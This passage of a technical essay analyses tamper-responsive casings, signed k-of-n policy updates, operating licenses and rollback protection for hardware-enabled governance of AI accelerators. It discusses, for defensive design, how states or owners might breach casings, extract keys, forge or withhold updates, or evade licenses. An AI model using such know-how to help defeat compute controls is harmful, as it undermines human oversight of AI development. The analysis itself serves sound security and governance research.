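The casing could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators or a whole rack. A larger casing is quicker to develop because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. It also reduces the need for encryption. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, for example, a rack-sized casing would contain all the fast traffic between accelerators. With tray-sized casings, the chips would have to encrypt the traffic that travels between trays.

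However, breaching a larger casing frees more chips, and more hardware failures will occur inside it. Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough failure rate. Petrie and Aarne report that the run used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. If that share applied to all 466, there was about one hardware interruption for every 2,400 days of work by a single chip.

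| Casing | Accelerators inside | Breaches needed to free 100,000 accelerators | Average time between hardware interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 100,000 | 6.5 years |
| NVL72 tray | 4 | 25,000 | 20 months |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | About 1,400 | 33 days |

At these intervals, a rack would have about 44 hardware interruptions in four years, though newer chips may fail more or less often and not every fault requires someone to open the casing. If a quarter of the interruptions meant a dead accelerator, a permanently sealed rack would need 11 spares. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares, and note that this is easier in an NVL72, where the accelerators communicate through central switches. In the grids that connect Google's TPU accelerators, one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

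A rack-sized casing suits verification because technicians can open it under supervision and reseal it. For enforcement, a casing around each accelerator looks better, because technicians can replace a faulty unit without opening its casing and an attacker has to breach a separate casing for every chip. Building the casing into the chip's package would also protect the chip from early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to get through. A second, larger casing around the package would make it harder to get that equipment into place.

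### Getting the heat out

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so 72 of them give off up to 86 kilowatts, all of which has to cross the casing.

If the casing passes between the chip and its cooler, it has to conduct heat very well. The interim report considered a copper casing 2 centimeters thick over a chip of 820 square millimeters that gives off 700 watts, about the same as an H100. The temperature difference across the copper equals the heat flow per square meter, times the thickness, divided by copper's conductivity:

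(700 ÷ 0.00082) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 42°C

With the outside at 20°C, the chip would be at 62°C, which an accelerator can tolerate. Heat would also spread sideways through the copper, so the real temperature difference could be smaller.

The sensors could be a bigger problem than the metal. Ordinary plastics conduct heat roughly 2,000 times less well than copper, so by the same formula, a 0.1 mm plastic film carrying the sensing wires would add more than 400°C. Designers would have to use another material between the chip and the cooler or keep the sensing wires out of the heat's path.

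Alternatively, the casing can enclose the cooler. Air cooling then needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, the pipes can pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside can transfer its heat to a second loop outside. The closed loop seems safer because no coolant crosses the boundary, and it fits the industry's move towards liquid cooling.

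### Detecting a break-in

One common sensor is a fine conducting mesh that covers the inside of the casing. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and a cut or a drilled hole changes the reading.

Radio sensing measures how radio signals travel inside the casing. Opening the casing or inserting a tool changes the signal pattern. This method could protect a casing with many air holes, where a continuous mesh is impractical. But according to Petrie and Aarne, researchers had tested the prototype only with metal probes, and the moving fans or coolant in an AI server might also disturb the pattern.

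A third approach derives the device's secret key from its casing, using a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The electrical properties of the casing's mesh vary slightly and randomly from one casing to the next. Each time the device needs the key, it measures these properties and computes the key from them. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. This works without a battery because the key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off.

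PUFs have three weaknesses as a means of enforcement:

1. Producing the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a designer would probably need both.
2. Losing the key has to stop the accelerator from working. The manufacturer could use the key to encrypt the accelerator's firmware, but a single employee who leaked an unencrypted copy would let attackers run every chip of that model.
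3. The key passes through ordinary wires and registers while the device uses it, and an attacker might read it there. The designer has to position these parts so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

Casings can also contain sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage changes and sudden temperature changes. If several sensors can each trigger the response independently, an attacker can't prevent it by disabling just one, but each of these sensors is also another source of false alarms.

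### False alarms and remote triggers

Suppose each of 100,000 casings holds one accelerator and has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of destroying it by mistake. The owner would lose about 100 accelerators a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Most owners could accept that 0.1 percent loss. If each casing instead enclosed a rack of 72 accelerators, with the same total number of accelerators and the same false-alarm rate per casing, the average loss would be the same, but each false alarm would destroy 72 accelerators.

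False alarms with a shared cause are more dangerous than isolated ones. A failed cooling system could overheat thousands of chips at once, and if the temperature sensors registered the heat as an attack, the owner could lose most of a data center in minutes. Petrie and colleagues warn that sensors designed for cooler devices may need to be recalibrated for accelerators.

The chip could respond to an ambiguous reading by erasing its keys and stopping the accelerator until someone inspects it, and destroy the accelerator only after a clear breach. This would reduce the cost of false alarms. Attackers would then try to keep every reading in the ambiguous range, so the chip would have to remain unusable until the inspector installed new keys.

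Someone could also try to trigger the tamper response on purpose, so Petrie and colleagues keep it separate from the guarantee processor. This prevents a software bug or stolen signing keys from destroying a chip, though signed policy could still stop it from running.

The sensors can safely signal to the guarantee processor that all is well, but there must be no wire through which the processor can send them commands or new alarm thresholds. Because the thresholds can't be changed later, manufacturers should test them in working data centers before relying on a destructive response. An attacker might also set off the sensors by hacking the building's cooling controls, so heat alone should never trigger destruction.

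### How good existing casings are

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, is the closest thing to a test for these casings. Level 2 requires tamper evidence. Level 4, the highest, requires protection on all sides that detects a break-in and erases the keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, sold by IBM and a smaller American company, Private Machines.

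That count is now out of date. At least some of the ratings, including that of IBM's 4770 security card, were under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558*. Since 21 September 2026, NIST has accepted certificates under the old standard only for existing systems. Its current list has 771 certificates, including one from 9 November 2026 for Private Machines' ENFORCER R2. The list doesn't include security levels, so it doesn't show how many products now have the top rating.

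AI accelerators are well below that level. Nvidia's H100 was certified at Level 2 under FIPS 140-3 in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, which worked with Nvidia on the certification. A server-sized casing seems possible, since HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud server certified at Level 4 under the old standard. That description is the vendor's own, and an ordinary server is much easier to cool than a rack of accelerators.

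The interim report mentioned that a team was building a flexHEG proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The team did not intend it to meet all the security requirements, so it can test whether the parts work together but not whether the casing would stop a serious attacker.

### What a state could do

The published assessments have become more pessimistic. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could get through the best casings. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne judged that states "can likely compromise" them. Nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, but this is weak evidence that they are secure, because a state that had broken one would keep it secret. Researchers extracted a key from an older IBM device by attacking its software rather than its casing.

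The most important unknown is how much it would cost a state to open each additional device. If a state spent $100 million developing a method and used it on 100,000 accelerators, the development cost would be only $1,000 each, far less than the chips are worth. The casing would then deter the state only if each further breach needed a lot of skilled labor or often failed. If half of all attempts destroyed the accelerator, for example, the state would lose one chip for every chip it successfully opened. Stealing a model could be much cheaper, since it might require only one successful breach.

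Secrecy is another difficulty. Makers of the best casings publish little about their designs, probably because a hidden design is harder to attack. But rival states would want to examine the design before trusting it, and a state that helped with the design could introduce a subtle weakness, such as a vulnerability to one kind of laser. PUFs may help because the parties could publish the whole design while the key still depended on random differences between casings. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether any casing could withstand an attack by a state.

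## Authorizing policy updates and getting them installed

While the casing is intact, an owner can change the policy only by installing a signed update. Suppose seven states control a flexHEG, and any five of them can approve an update. Developers have found a way to split one large training run into several small ones, which version 7 of the policy software counts separately. The states want to fix this with version 8, which counts operations differently.

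### Building, reviewing and signing

Engineers write version 8 as source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that the guarantee processor runs. The states review the source code but sign the binary, so they need to know that the binary came from that source code. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues suggested that chip owners could compile updates themselves from open source code. This works as a check if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Each state can then build version 8 on its own machines and compare hashes with the other six. The hashes could still match on a bad file if all seven states used the same compromised compiler.

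*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes CHAINIAC, a system in which developers publish a tree of hashes that ties each software package to its binary files. Users can verify the whole supply chain.

Each state that approves version 8 signs that version's hash. The signing keys should stay on machines with no internet connection, as The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, recommends for its most important keys. The specification is the best source of tested remedies for security problems in updating. Work on it began in 2009, after two of its designers found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing Linux software.

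### The k-of-n check

Petrie and Aarne give sample code for checking an update. Its inputs are the firmware file, a list of signatures labeled with the signers' names, a table of authorized signers with their public keys, and the required number *k*. It works as follows:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the firmware file.
2. Start an empty set of signers whose signatures are valid.
3. Take the next signature. If the signer's name isn't in the table, skip it.
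4. If that signer is already in the set, skip it too, so that no state can vote twice.
5. Look up the signer's public key and test the signature against the hash. If it is valid, add the signer to the set.
6. If the set now has *k* members, accept the update.
7. Otherwise, return to step 3. If there are no signatures left, reject the update.

A false signature does no harm. If someone attaches random data labeled with a state's name, the code discards it and can still count that state's real signature if it appears later in the list.

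However, the code counts names, not keys. If the table contained the same public key under two names, its holder could vote twice. The Update Framework avoids this by naming each key by its hash, so the same key always has the same name.

A more serious gap is that the code checks only the signatures on the firmware's hash, not the firmware's age. Version 7's signatures are still valid, so the device also needs rollback protection to refuse older versions. The version number, the expiry date and the chip models the update is for all have to be inside the signed file, where any change to them would change the hash. If they were on an unsigned label, an attacker could put a false label on a genuine update.

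#### Different thresholds for different changes

The states may want to require five signatures for new software but only four to change a number, such as the limit on a training run. The sample code has a single signature threshold, *k*, so to support both rules the device would have to identify the type of update before counting signatures.

If the device relied on an update's own description, four states could install a new program by labeling it a parameter change. A safer design puts parameter files in memory that the processor can read but can't run. The device then checks that each number is within its permitted range, for example 10^25 to 10^27 operations. Changing the range takes five signatures.

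The ranges matter as much as the thresholds. If the range for the training limit included zero, four states could stop all training without changing the software.

### How many signatures to require

A higher *k* makes it harder for a thief to forge an update, but it also makes deadlock more likely. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each of the seven keys, independently of the others. Forging an update takes at least five keys:

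21 × 0.05^5 × 0.95^2 + 7 × 0.05^6 × 0.95 + 0.05^7 ≈ 0.000006, or 0.0006%

The numbers 21 and 7 are the ways to choose five or six keys out of seven. Now suppose each signer also has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when the states need an update. Deadlock occurs if at least three are missing, which has a probability of about 0.38 percent. The same method gives the figures for other thresholds:

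| Signatures required | Chance of a forged update | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 4.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00000008% | 30% |

Deadlock usually ends when a signer returns, while a forged update can be permanent, so it makes sense to accept a higher risk of deadlock than of forgery. Requiring five of seven signatures does this. Requiring a sixth would reduce the already tiny risk of forgery but make deadlock about 12 times as likely.

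Requiring every signature is fragile, even among experts. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel the result of an online election because one of three trustees lost their part of the decryption key, and nobody could decrypt the votes without all three parts (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association decided to rerun the election with a two-of-three rule, which gives up the original protection against two trustees working together.

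#### Why allies don't count as independent signers

The table understates the risks if some of the signers are allies. Suppose four of the seven states buy the same signing machine, and there is a 5 percent chance that a flaw in it gives a thief all four keys. The thief then needs only one of the other three keys. The chance of a forged update is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95^3), or about 0.7 percent, which is more than 1,000 times the figure for independent keys. If a fault has the same chance of disabling all four machines at once, the risk of deadlock rises to about 5 percent.

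Allies can also agree to act together, in which case nobody has to steal anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a controlling group could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one rival uses, or press a leading AI developer to share its technology. The paper therefore expects major states to insist on a veto. A state can block an update alone if it holds *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which is three in a 5-of-7 system. (The paper gives *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

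A designer should therefore consider which signers are allied, as well as how many must sign. If five of the seven signing states belong to one alliance, a 5-of-7 quorum lets that alliance authorize updates without the consent of the other two.

### Installing the update and proving it

Five states have now signed version 8. The file contains nothing secret, and any change to it would invalidate the signatures, so it can reach the chip over the internet or on a memory stick. The fixed core checks the signatures and version number, stores the new software and restarts to run it.

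The core has to make these checks itself at installation, even if another computer has already made them. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) reports that researchers found Uptane, a version of The Update Framework for cars, vulnerable to rollback because the car did not properly verify software during installation.

The device can then prove which version it is running by signing a report. The inspector sends a random number that the report must include, so the owner can't reuse an old one. *ASSURED* (2018) describes similar reports in Uptane, where each small computer in a car signs a statement about its software and the car's main computer sends the collected statements to the update service.

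The report should also include the stored minimum version. Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that regulators need to verify that this number has gone up. A chip that runs version 8 but still has a minimum of 7 could go back to version 7.

### Why enforcement needs expiring permission

Updates can stay voluntary when chips are used for verification, because other states can reject reports from chips running an outdated policy. *International Security Applications* suggests that updated devices could also refuse to share advanced models with devices that can't prove they have a later update, which could add to the pressure to update.

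That isn't enough for enforcement, because an owner who wants to split a training run can keep version 7 and never send anyone a report. A state could also sign version 8, wait for its rivals to install it, and delay installing it on its own chips, so that for a while only that state could break the new rule.

The usual solution is an operating license that includes a minimum version number. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator if it has run too long without a license, or if its software is older than the license allows. Once version 8 is ready, the states make 8 the minimum in every new license. Version 7 then works only until the last old license expires.

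The Update Framework protects against a similar problem called a freeze attack, in which an attacker hides new updates from a computer so that it keeps running old software. An automated service regularly signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest version, so a computer that receives only expired statements can detect that something is wrong. The framework protects users who want updates, and it leaves the response to the software that uses it. But an AI chip's owner may be the one hiding the updates, so the core has to respond by stopping the accelerator.

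*International Security Applications* instead proposes an expiry date in each update, so chips don't need separate licenses. The first versions might last one month, because they are likely to have bugs, and later ones three months or more. Individual licenses, however, let a regulator refuse particular chips, such as ones that an inspector could not find.

#### Measuring time

A license can expire on a date or after a certain amount of use. Expiry on a date requires a clock that the owner can't turn back and that keeps running when the building's power is off.

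Usage is easier to measure, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licenses for a set number of operations or memory transfers. But owners can stockpile these licenses, so Petrie suggests that regulators could require signed evidence that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing it more.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design that needs neither a clock nor a permanent record of used licenses. Each security block on the chip generates a random number, and the regulator signs a license for that number only. The license adds to an allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls with every operation. With 128-bit random numbers, the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier licenses is about 1 in 10^25. An owner could still build up a large allowance by collecting licenses while the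 chip is on but idle, so the core should also cap the allowance.

#### Delivering licenses offline

Data centers that keep their most sensitive machines off the internet can still use licenses, because a license is only a small signed file. In Petrie's design, an owner can email the regulator a list of chip numbers and carry the licenses in by hand. The manufacturer could distribute licenses from its existing servers, but Petrie thinks it should not decide who gets them, because it might approve a customer just to avoid bad publicity.

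Carrying files by hand becomes tedious if licenses are short-lived. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a connection that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Licenses can enter through it, but secrets can't leave through it. But a data diode doesn't work by itself if each license is issued for a random number, because that number has to leave the building first.

#### How long a license should last

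An owner who loads a 90-day license just before the states discover the splitting trick can ignore version 8 for up to 90 days. That is long enough to start and finish a 54-day training run. Shorter licenses reduce the delay, but they give owners less time to cope if the licensing system breaks down. The table assumes that owners renew each license when half of its time is left:

| License length | Longest time an owner can ignore a rule | Renewals per chip per year | Licensing outage that every chip can survive |
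|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 730 | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 104 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 24 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 8 | 45 days |

An emergency signal can't get around this trade-off because, as *Embedded Off-Switches* explains, no "off" command can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. The paper suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup.

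License length can be a policy setting, as Petrie and colleagues proposed for their update interval. It would be reasonable to start with 30-day licenses and shorten them once the delivery system has proved reliable. The states can't shorten a license they have already issued, so they have to choose the length before an emergency. Issuing several licenses in advance also defeats their purpose, because an owner with four undated 90-day licenses that all permit version 7 could ignore version 8 for almost a year.

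#### How many states should sign a license

If licenses need many signatures, a few states can stop every chip by refusing to sign. *International Security Applications* therefore considers letting any one of several major states issue a valid license, so that disabling someone's chips would require all of those states to refuse. But a state could then issue its own chips licenses that require only version 7 or later, and never install version 8.

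If a license needs *e* signatures from *n* states, any *e* states can keep the old rules in force, and any *n* − *e* + 1 can shut the chips down. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising *e* makes the first kind of abuse harder and the second easier. With seven states and *e* = 1, one state can avoid an update, but a shutdown takes all seven. With *e* = 5, avoiding an update takes five states and a shutdown takes three.

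### Repairing failures

#### A faulty update

Suppose version 8 has a bug that keeps it from starting. Rollback protection is meant to stop the owner from returning to version 7, even then. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues left recovery from bad updates to future work, but ordinary devices use a method that would solve most of the problem. The chip can keep version 7 in a second area of memory and raise its minimum version only after version 8 has started and passed some tests. If version 8 fails, the chip goes back to version 7.

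An owner might make version 8 fail on purpose, for example by cutting the power during the tests. The owner could then keep using version 7, but only until the current license runs out, because the next license sets a higher minimum version.

If the states discover a bug in version 8 after the minimum version has gone up, they have to sign a version 9, which could be a corrected program or the old one with a new number. The chip must be able to install it even if version 8 doesn't work at all, so the part of the core that receives updates can't depend on the policy software. The Update Framework similarly requires that an error during an update not prevent later updates.

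Forced updates can also give every chip the same bug at once. If accelerators cost $30,000 each and last four years, 100,000 of them lose about $2 million in value each day they sit idle. The states could reduce this risk by trying version 8 on 1 percent of chips for a week or two before requiring it on the rest.

#### Lost and stolen keys

If each remaining signer has the same 5 percent chance of being unavailable, losing one key in a 5-of-7 quorum raises the risk of deadlock from 0.38 to 3.3 percent, and losing a second raises it to 23 percent. The states should therefore replace a lost key immediately. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several locations, which makes losses less likely but gives attackers more copies to steal.

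When keys are replaced, a mistake in the new list could leave no one able to authorize updates. The Update Framework requires the file that makes the change to be signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. If the old list needs two signatures and the new list needs three, the file must have at least two old signatures and three new ones. The old signatures authorize the change, and the new ones prove that enough of the new keys work. Petrie and Aarne's sample code checks signatures against only one list, so a designer would have to add the second check.

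The same procedure removes a stolen key if the thief has fewer than five. With five, the thief can replace all the signers and lock out the real states. The Update Framework calls safe recovery from this "nearly impossible" and advises choosing a threshold that makes such a theft extremely unlikely. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would at least limit how many chips one theft affects.

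A stolen licensing key does less harm than five stolen update keys, since the thief can't install new policy. The Update Framework allows the key that signs its short-lived statements to stay online, on the grounds that losing it poses little risk to users. The risk is greater for AI chips, because smugglers with a licensing key could run old software indefinitely. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, for example two-thirds of them, to sign each license.

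#### Signers who refuse

A signer may be available but refuse to sign. If version 7 is about to expire and the states can't agree on version 8, every chip could stop working. A state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips would gain a great deal by refusing to sign, because that would disable everyone else's.

*International Security Applications* proposes letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version so that the chips keep running during negotiations. The paper also considers leaving the veto in place, on the view that AI development should perhaps continue only if every major party consents. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for AI research, so that hospitals and other users of finished models kept service during a dispute.

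Extensions create an opportunity to cheat. All seven states could agree on version 8, and then a few could secretly extend version 7 for their own data centers. The chips there would be unable to detect that version 8 exists. Requiring signed reports of the installed version would help, but a state could move some chips to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit.

*International Security Applications* also suggests keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signs and refuse to sign two conflicting extensions. The details still need research. One difficulty is that a state could break into its own device, since it has unlimited time to work on it.

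#### Public logs

Another remedy is to make secretly signed statements useless. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes CoSi, a system in which many independent servers, called witnesses, add their signatures to every statement an authority makes. Users reject any statement with too few witness signatures. A thief with the authority's keys must therefore show a forged statement to many witnesses, so the forgery is likely to be detected immediately.

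For AI chips, the witnesses would publish each update or extension without judging its merits. The fixed core would check their signatures along with those of the states, and it could do this offline because the witnesses' signatures travel with the file. Signatures from 20 witnesses using the smallest standard SLH-DSA signatures would add about 157 kilobytes, which is negligible for a firmware update. Adding that much to every license for every chip would be inconvenient, but the witnesses could sign one hash covering a whole day's licenses.

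A log would also help settle disputes about who signed an update. A state can easily prove that it signed an update by showing the signature, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving that it did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. If chips accept only updates published in the log, the absence of a state's signature from the log shows that the state did not help authorize any update that a chip could have installed.

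The witnesses have to be independent of the signers, or a state could use its own witnesses to approve a secret extension. A log can't undo a forged update, but the other states can see from it that something has gone wrong, and they have until the affected chips install the update to respond.

#### A chip that has been in storage

A chip stored in a warehouse for three years will have an expired license and an outdated list of signers. If the states have replaced most of their keys, the chip can't verify the signatures on the latest update.

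The Update Framework solves this by keeping every past list of keys. The chip uses the list it has to check the next one, and continues until it reaches the current list. It checks the expiry date of only that last list. If the states changed the list every three months, a chip three years behind would have to process 12 lists. All of them must be preserved, because the chip could not get past a missing one.

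*A Modular End-to-End Framework for Secure Firmware Updates on Embedded Systems* (2020) describes an obsolete-firmware attack on devices that have been offline or neglected. An AI chip kept in storage is open to the same attack. If the chip has version 3, rollback protection won't stop its owner from installing version 7, which is newer but still allows split training runs. A license that requires version 8 or later prevents the chip from running version 7.

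Old keys are more dangerous because the stored chip still trusts the signers of three years ago. Anyone who obtains five of their retired keys could sign a false list and take control of the chip. The states should destroy retired keys and have the witnesses sign each new list, so that a thief with only the old keys could not start a false chain of lists.

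## Limiting what future policies may require

Even a core that checks signatures perfectly will install a harmful policy if enough signers approve it. Suppose five of seven states sign a policy update that stops any accelerator whose owner doesn't send them a daily log of the accelerator's work. The signatures are genuine and the version number is higher than the last one, so the chip accepts the update. The owner must then either send the logs or lose the use of the chip when its license expires.

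The checks on updates therefore protect owners only to the extent that the signers act responsibly. Protecting owners from the signers requires limiting what even a valid policy can do.

### Dalrymple's original idea

In Dalrymple's first concept of a flexHEG, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, each chip would enforce a public ruleset that several states had agreed on, without outside help. The chip would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Each ruleset would also limit what later rulesets could require. If the first one ruled out any requirement to report to an authority, no later group of signers could add that requirement, however large their majority.

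In *flexHEG*, a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Dalrymple (2025) used three standard terms from computer security to divide control between owners and authorities. Confidentiality means nobody else can read your data, integrity means nobody can alter it, and availability means nobody can erase it or stop you from computing. Owners should be guaranteed confidentiality and integrity whatever firmware the device later receives. Authorities should be able to restrict availability, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner to resist.

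He also set more specific criteria:

- No future firmware can turn the device into a tool for covert surveillance.
- The device works without any connection to the outside world, or with a data diode that lets data in but not out. Even a location check can work this way, because the chip can receive signed satellite broadcasts without answering them.
- The authorities can restrict computing only through published policies. They have no secret lever for shutting down an owner's work.
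- The authorities can change the policy quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, in case of an AI emergency. A quorum can also change who belongs to the quorum.
- An update can irreversibly narrow the range of later policies, so that signers can make promises they are unable to break.

These criteria leave the authorities a great deal of power. One of Dalrymple's examples is a worldwide cap of 50,000 tradable tokens for running advanced AI agents. The last criterion matters because it would let signers permanently give up some of that power.

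The ten-minute target would be hard to enforce. An owner who disliked an emergency policy could unplug the antenna to avoid receiving it. To prevent this, the chip would have to stop whenever it had received nothing for ten minutes, but then anyone who jammed the broadcast could halt a data center.

### Why the 2025 report postponed it

Two months after the talk, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged that restricting future updates was most likely infeasible on early devices. A chip has to recognize a certain kind of rule to block it. The signers would therefore have to write every ruleset in a formal language, and someone would have to define terms such as "phoning home", "backdoor" and "kill switch" exactly in that language. The language would have to be general enough for rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to reason about reliably.

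The firmware that compares new rulesets with these definitions would also have to be permanent, so it would have to be correct from the start. Petrie and colleagues also doubted that the people who control the rules would choose to limit their own power.

The privacy part of the original idea also had problems. A chip can't detect a user's intent, and many safety properties have no precise definition, so authorities would need some information from owners. Since nobody could reasonably trust a new kind of device completely, early versions would also need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations.

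### Whether those reasons hold

The requirement that permanent firmware have no bugs has become easier to meet. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a project that the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that people can write software with no exploitable bugs. He expected AI to greatly reduce the work of producing the necessary proofs, and it has. But a proof only shows that code matches a definition, and the definitions are the hardest part of this problem.

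Even a simple numerical promise is hard to make permanent. Suppose the signers promise never to set the limit on a training run below 10^25 operations, and the fixed core rejects any lower number. A later version of the policy software could count every operation a thousand times. A run would then stop after 10^22 real operations, even though the stored limit was still 10^25. To prevent this, the core would have to do the counting itself, and then nobody could update the counting method when developers found a way around it.

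"Phoning home" is harder to define because an abusive rule doesn't have to mention reporting. A policy might reasonably require an auditor's signature before a chip can train on a dataset. But the auditor could refuse to sign until the chip's owner handed over its models, and the rule itself would be no different. To prevent this, the language would have to exclude every rule that depends on an outsider's approval, including operating licenses and any safety test that people have to judge.

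Neutrality between states raises the same difficulty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a ban on rulesets that disadvantage particular states, but a rule can slow a rival's chips without naming the rival.

Restricted languages do work for narrower purposes. The Linux operating system accepts small add-on programs written for a system called eBPF, but first checks that each program will finish and use only the memory it is allowed to. Those are properties of the program itself, whereas the abuse in the auditor example takes place outside the chip. Programmers have also had to fix bugs in the eBPF checker with updates, and a checker in a fixed core could not be updated.

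#### Limits that don't depend on the meaning of a rule

The reasons for postponing the idea are much weaker for limits that a circuit can enforce without interpreting the rules. For example, a chip could have a path that lets the guarantee processor read the accelerator's memory, and a fuse that disconnects that path. If the signers decided that they no longer needed to inspect models, they could burn the fuse, and no future ruleset could use the path. This would meet Dalrymple's last criterion for one power at a time, without requiring a formal language. The designer would have to choose the fuses carefully, because someone who stole enough signing keys could burn them too.

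The designer can also leave out any radio or network port that bypasses the owner. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues proposed that no information should leave the device without the owner's permission and review. This works for reports the owner can read, but a guarantee processor also encrypts traffic between chips, and a malicious policy could hide data in that traffic. A data diode around the whole data center would stop the leak, but a company that serves customers over the internet has to send data out.

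Another possibility is a permanent minimum speed. Petrie and Aarne describe a fallback that slows the accelerator but cannot be revoked, and note that its level would be hard to choose. If the circuit ignored any command to slow the chip below 10 percent of its normal speed, an owner of 100,000 H100s would always have the equivalent of 10,000. At their peak rate, those could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. With a minimum of 1 percent, the same computation would take 19 months, but that speed would be almost useless to a hospital that needed its AI system to keep working.

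#### Whether signers would limit themselves

Rival states have a reason to give up powers they fear each other having, but much less reason to give up powers they all want, such as seeing what companies do with their chips. Permanent limits that protect states from each other therefore seem more likely than permanent limits that protect private owners from governments.

### Weaker safeguards

Without general limits on future rules, a designer can still combine several partial protections. These differ in which abuses they prevent and in whether they let the signers fix a mistake against the owner's wishes.

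| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it still allows | Can signers repair it against the owner's will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of rival states | Rules that favor one state or bloc | Rules that all the signers want | Yes |
| Baseline ruleset | A complete shutdown | Any restriction on larger-scale work | No |
| Irrevocably allowed workloads | A ban on particular programs or models | Restrictions on everything else | No |
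| Time-limited commitment by the owner | Rules that outsiders impose through the chip | Pressure on the owner to commit | Not before it expires |
| Verification without forced updates | Shutdowns and new restrictions through the chip | Punishment for refusing to verify | No, but others can reject reports from old versions |

#### A quorum of rivals

Requiring every major state to sign gives each of them a veto over hostile rules. It also lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Each additional signer makes agreement slower and may make the rules weaker, so *International Security Applications* suggests smaller states could share one collective vote. States might accept a supermajority instead if they were unsure enough about which of them it would be used against.

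None of this helps an owner who objects to governments in general, because if all seven states want the daily logs, none of them will cast a veto.

#### The baseline ruleset

A chip with a baseline ruleset falls back to those rules when its license or full ruleset expires, instead of shutting down. If the baseline caps cluster size, it must also limit how much data can leave each cluster, or an owner could join many small clusters into a large one. The 2024 interim report suggests averaging this limit over several days. An owner could then load data quickly at the start of a job and remove the results at the end, but couldn't sustain the constant traffic needed to train across clusters. The maximum cluster size could depend on how much computing a dangerous model takes, or on how many unrestricted chips people can get anyway.

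For example, a cluster of 256 H100s would need more than six years at peak rate to perform 10^26 operations, so a baseline that allowed clusters of 256 chips would be a reasonable barrier to a training run of that size. But if someone found a flaw in the data limit that let them join 40 of these clusters, they could finish the run in about 57 days with the combined 10,240 chips.

The signers could write a corrected baseline, but they couldn't make anyone install it. The baseline protects owners because the chip will always accept it, whatever the signers later decide. If the signers could replace it to close a loophole, they could also replace it with a version that allowed nothing, and the chip couldn't distinguish the two. Honest owners might install the correction, but owners exploiting the flaw would not, and they could return to the flawed version at any time by letting their licenses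 expire.

Some compromises would make this less dangerous:

- The signers could require owners to install the corrected baseline before they receive another full license. This would reach everyone who wanted to do large-scale work, but the signers could use the same pressure to make owners accept a worse baseline.
- The chip could let the signers replace the baseline only after a long delay, such as a year. Owners would have time to object or move their work, but a known flaw would also stay open for a year.
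- The guarantee could end after a set period, such as four years, when the chip was no longer useful for frontier AI. Nobody could then exploit a flaw forever, although owners of old chips would lose their protection.

A baseline that only counts chips and limits data flow is small enough to prove things about thoroughly, so it looks more practical than a general limit on future rules. It would also make majority voting easier to accept, since an outvoted state could fall back to the baseline. But *International Security Applications* predicts that major states would refuse an arrangement that could exclude them from frontier AI research indefinitely.

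#### Workloads that stay allowed

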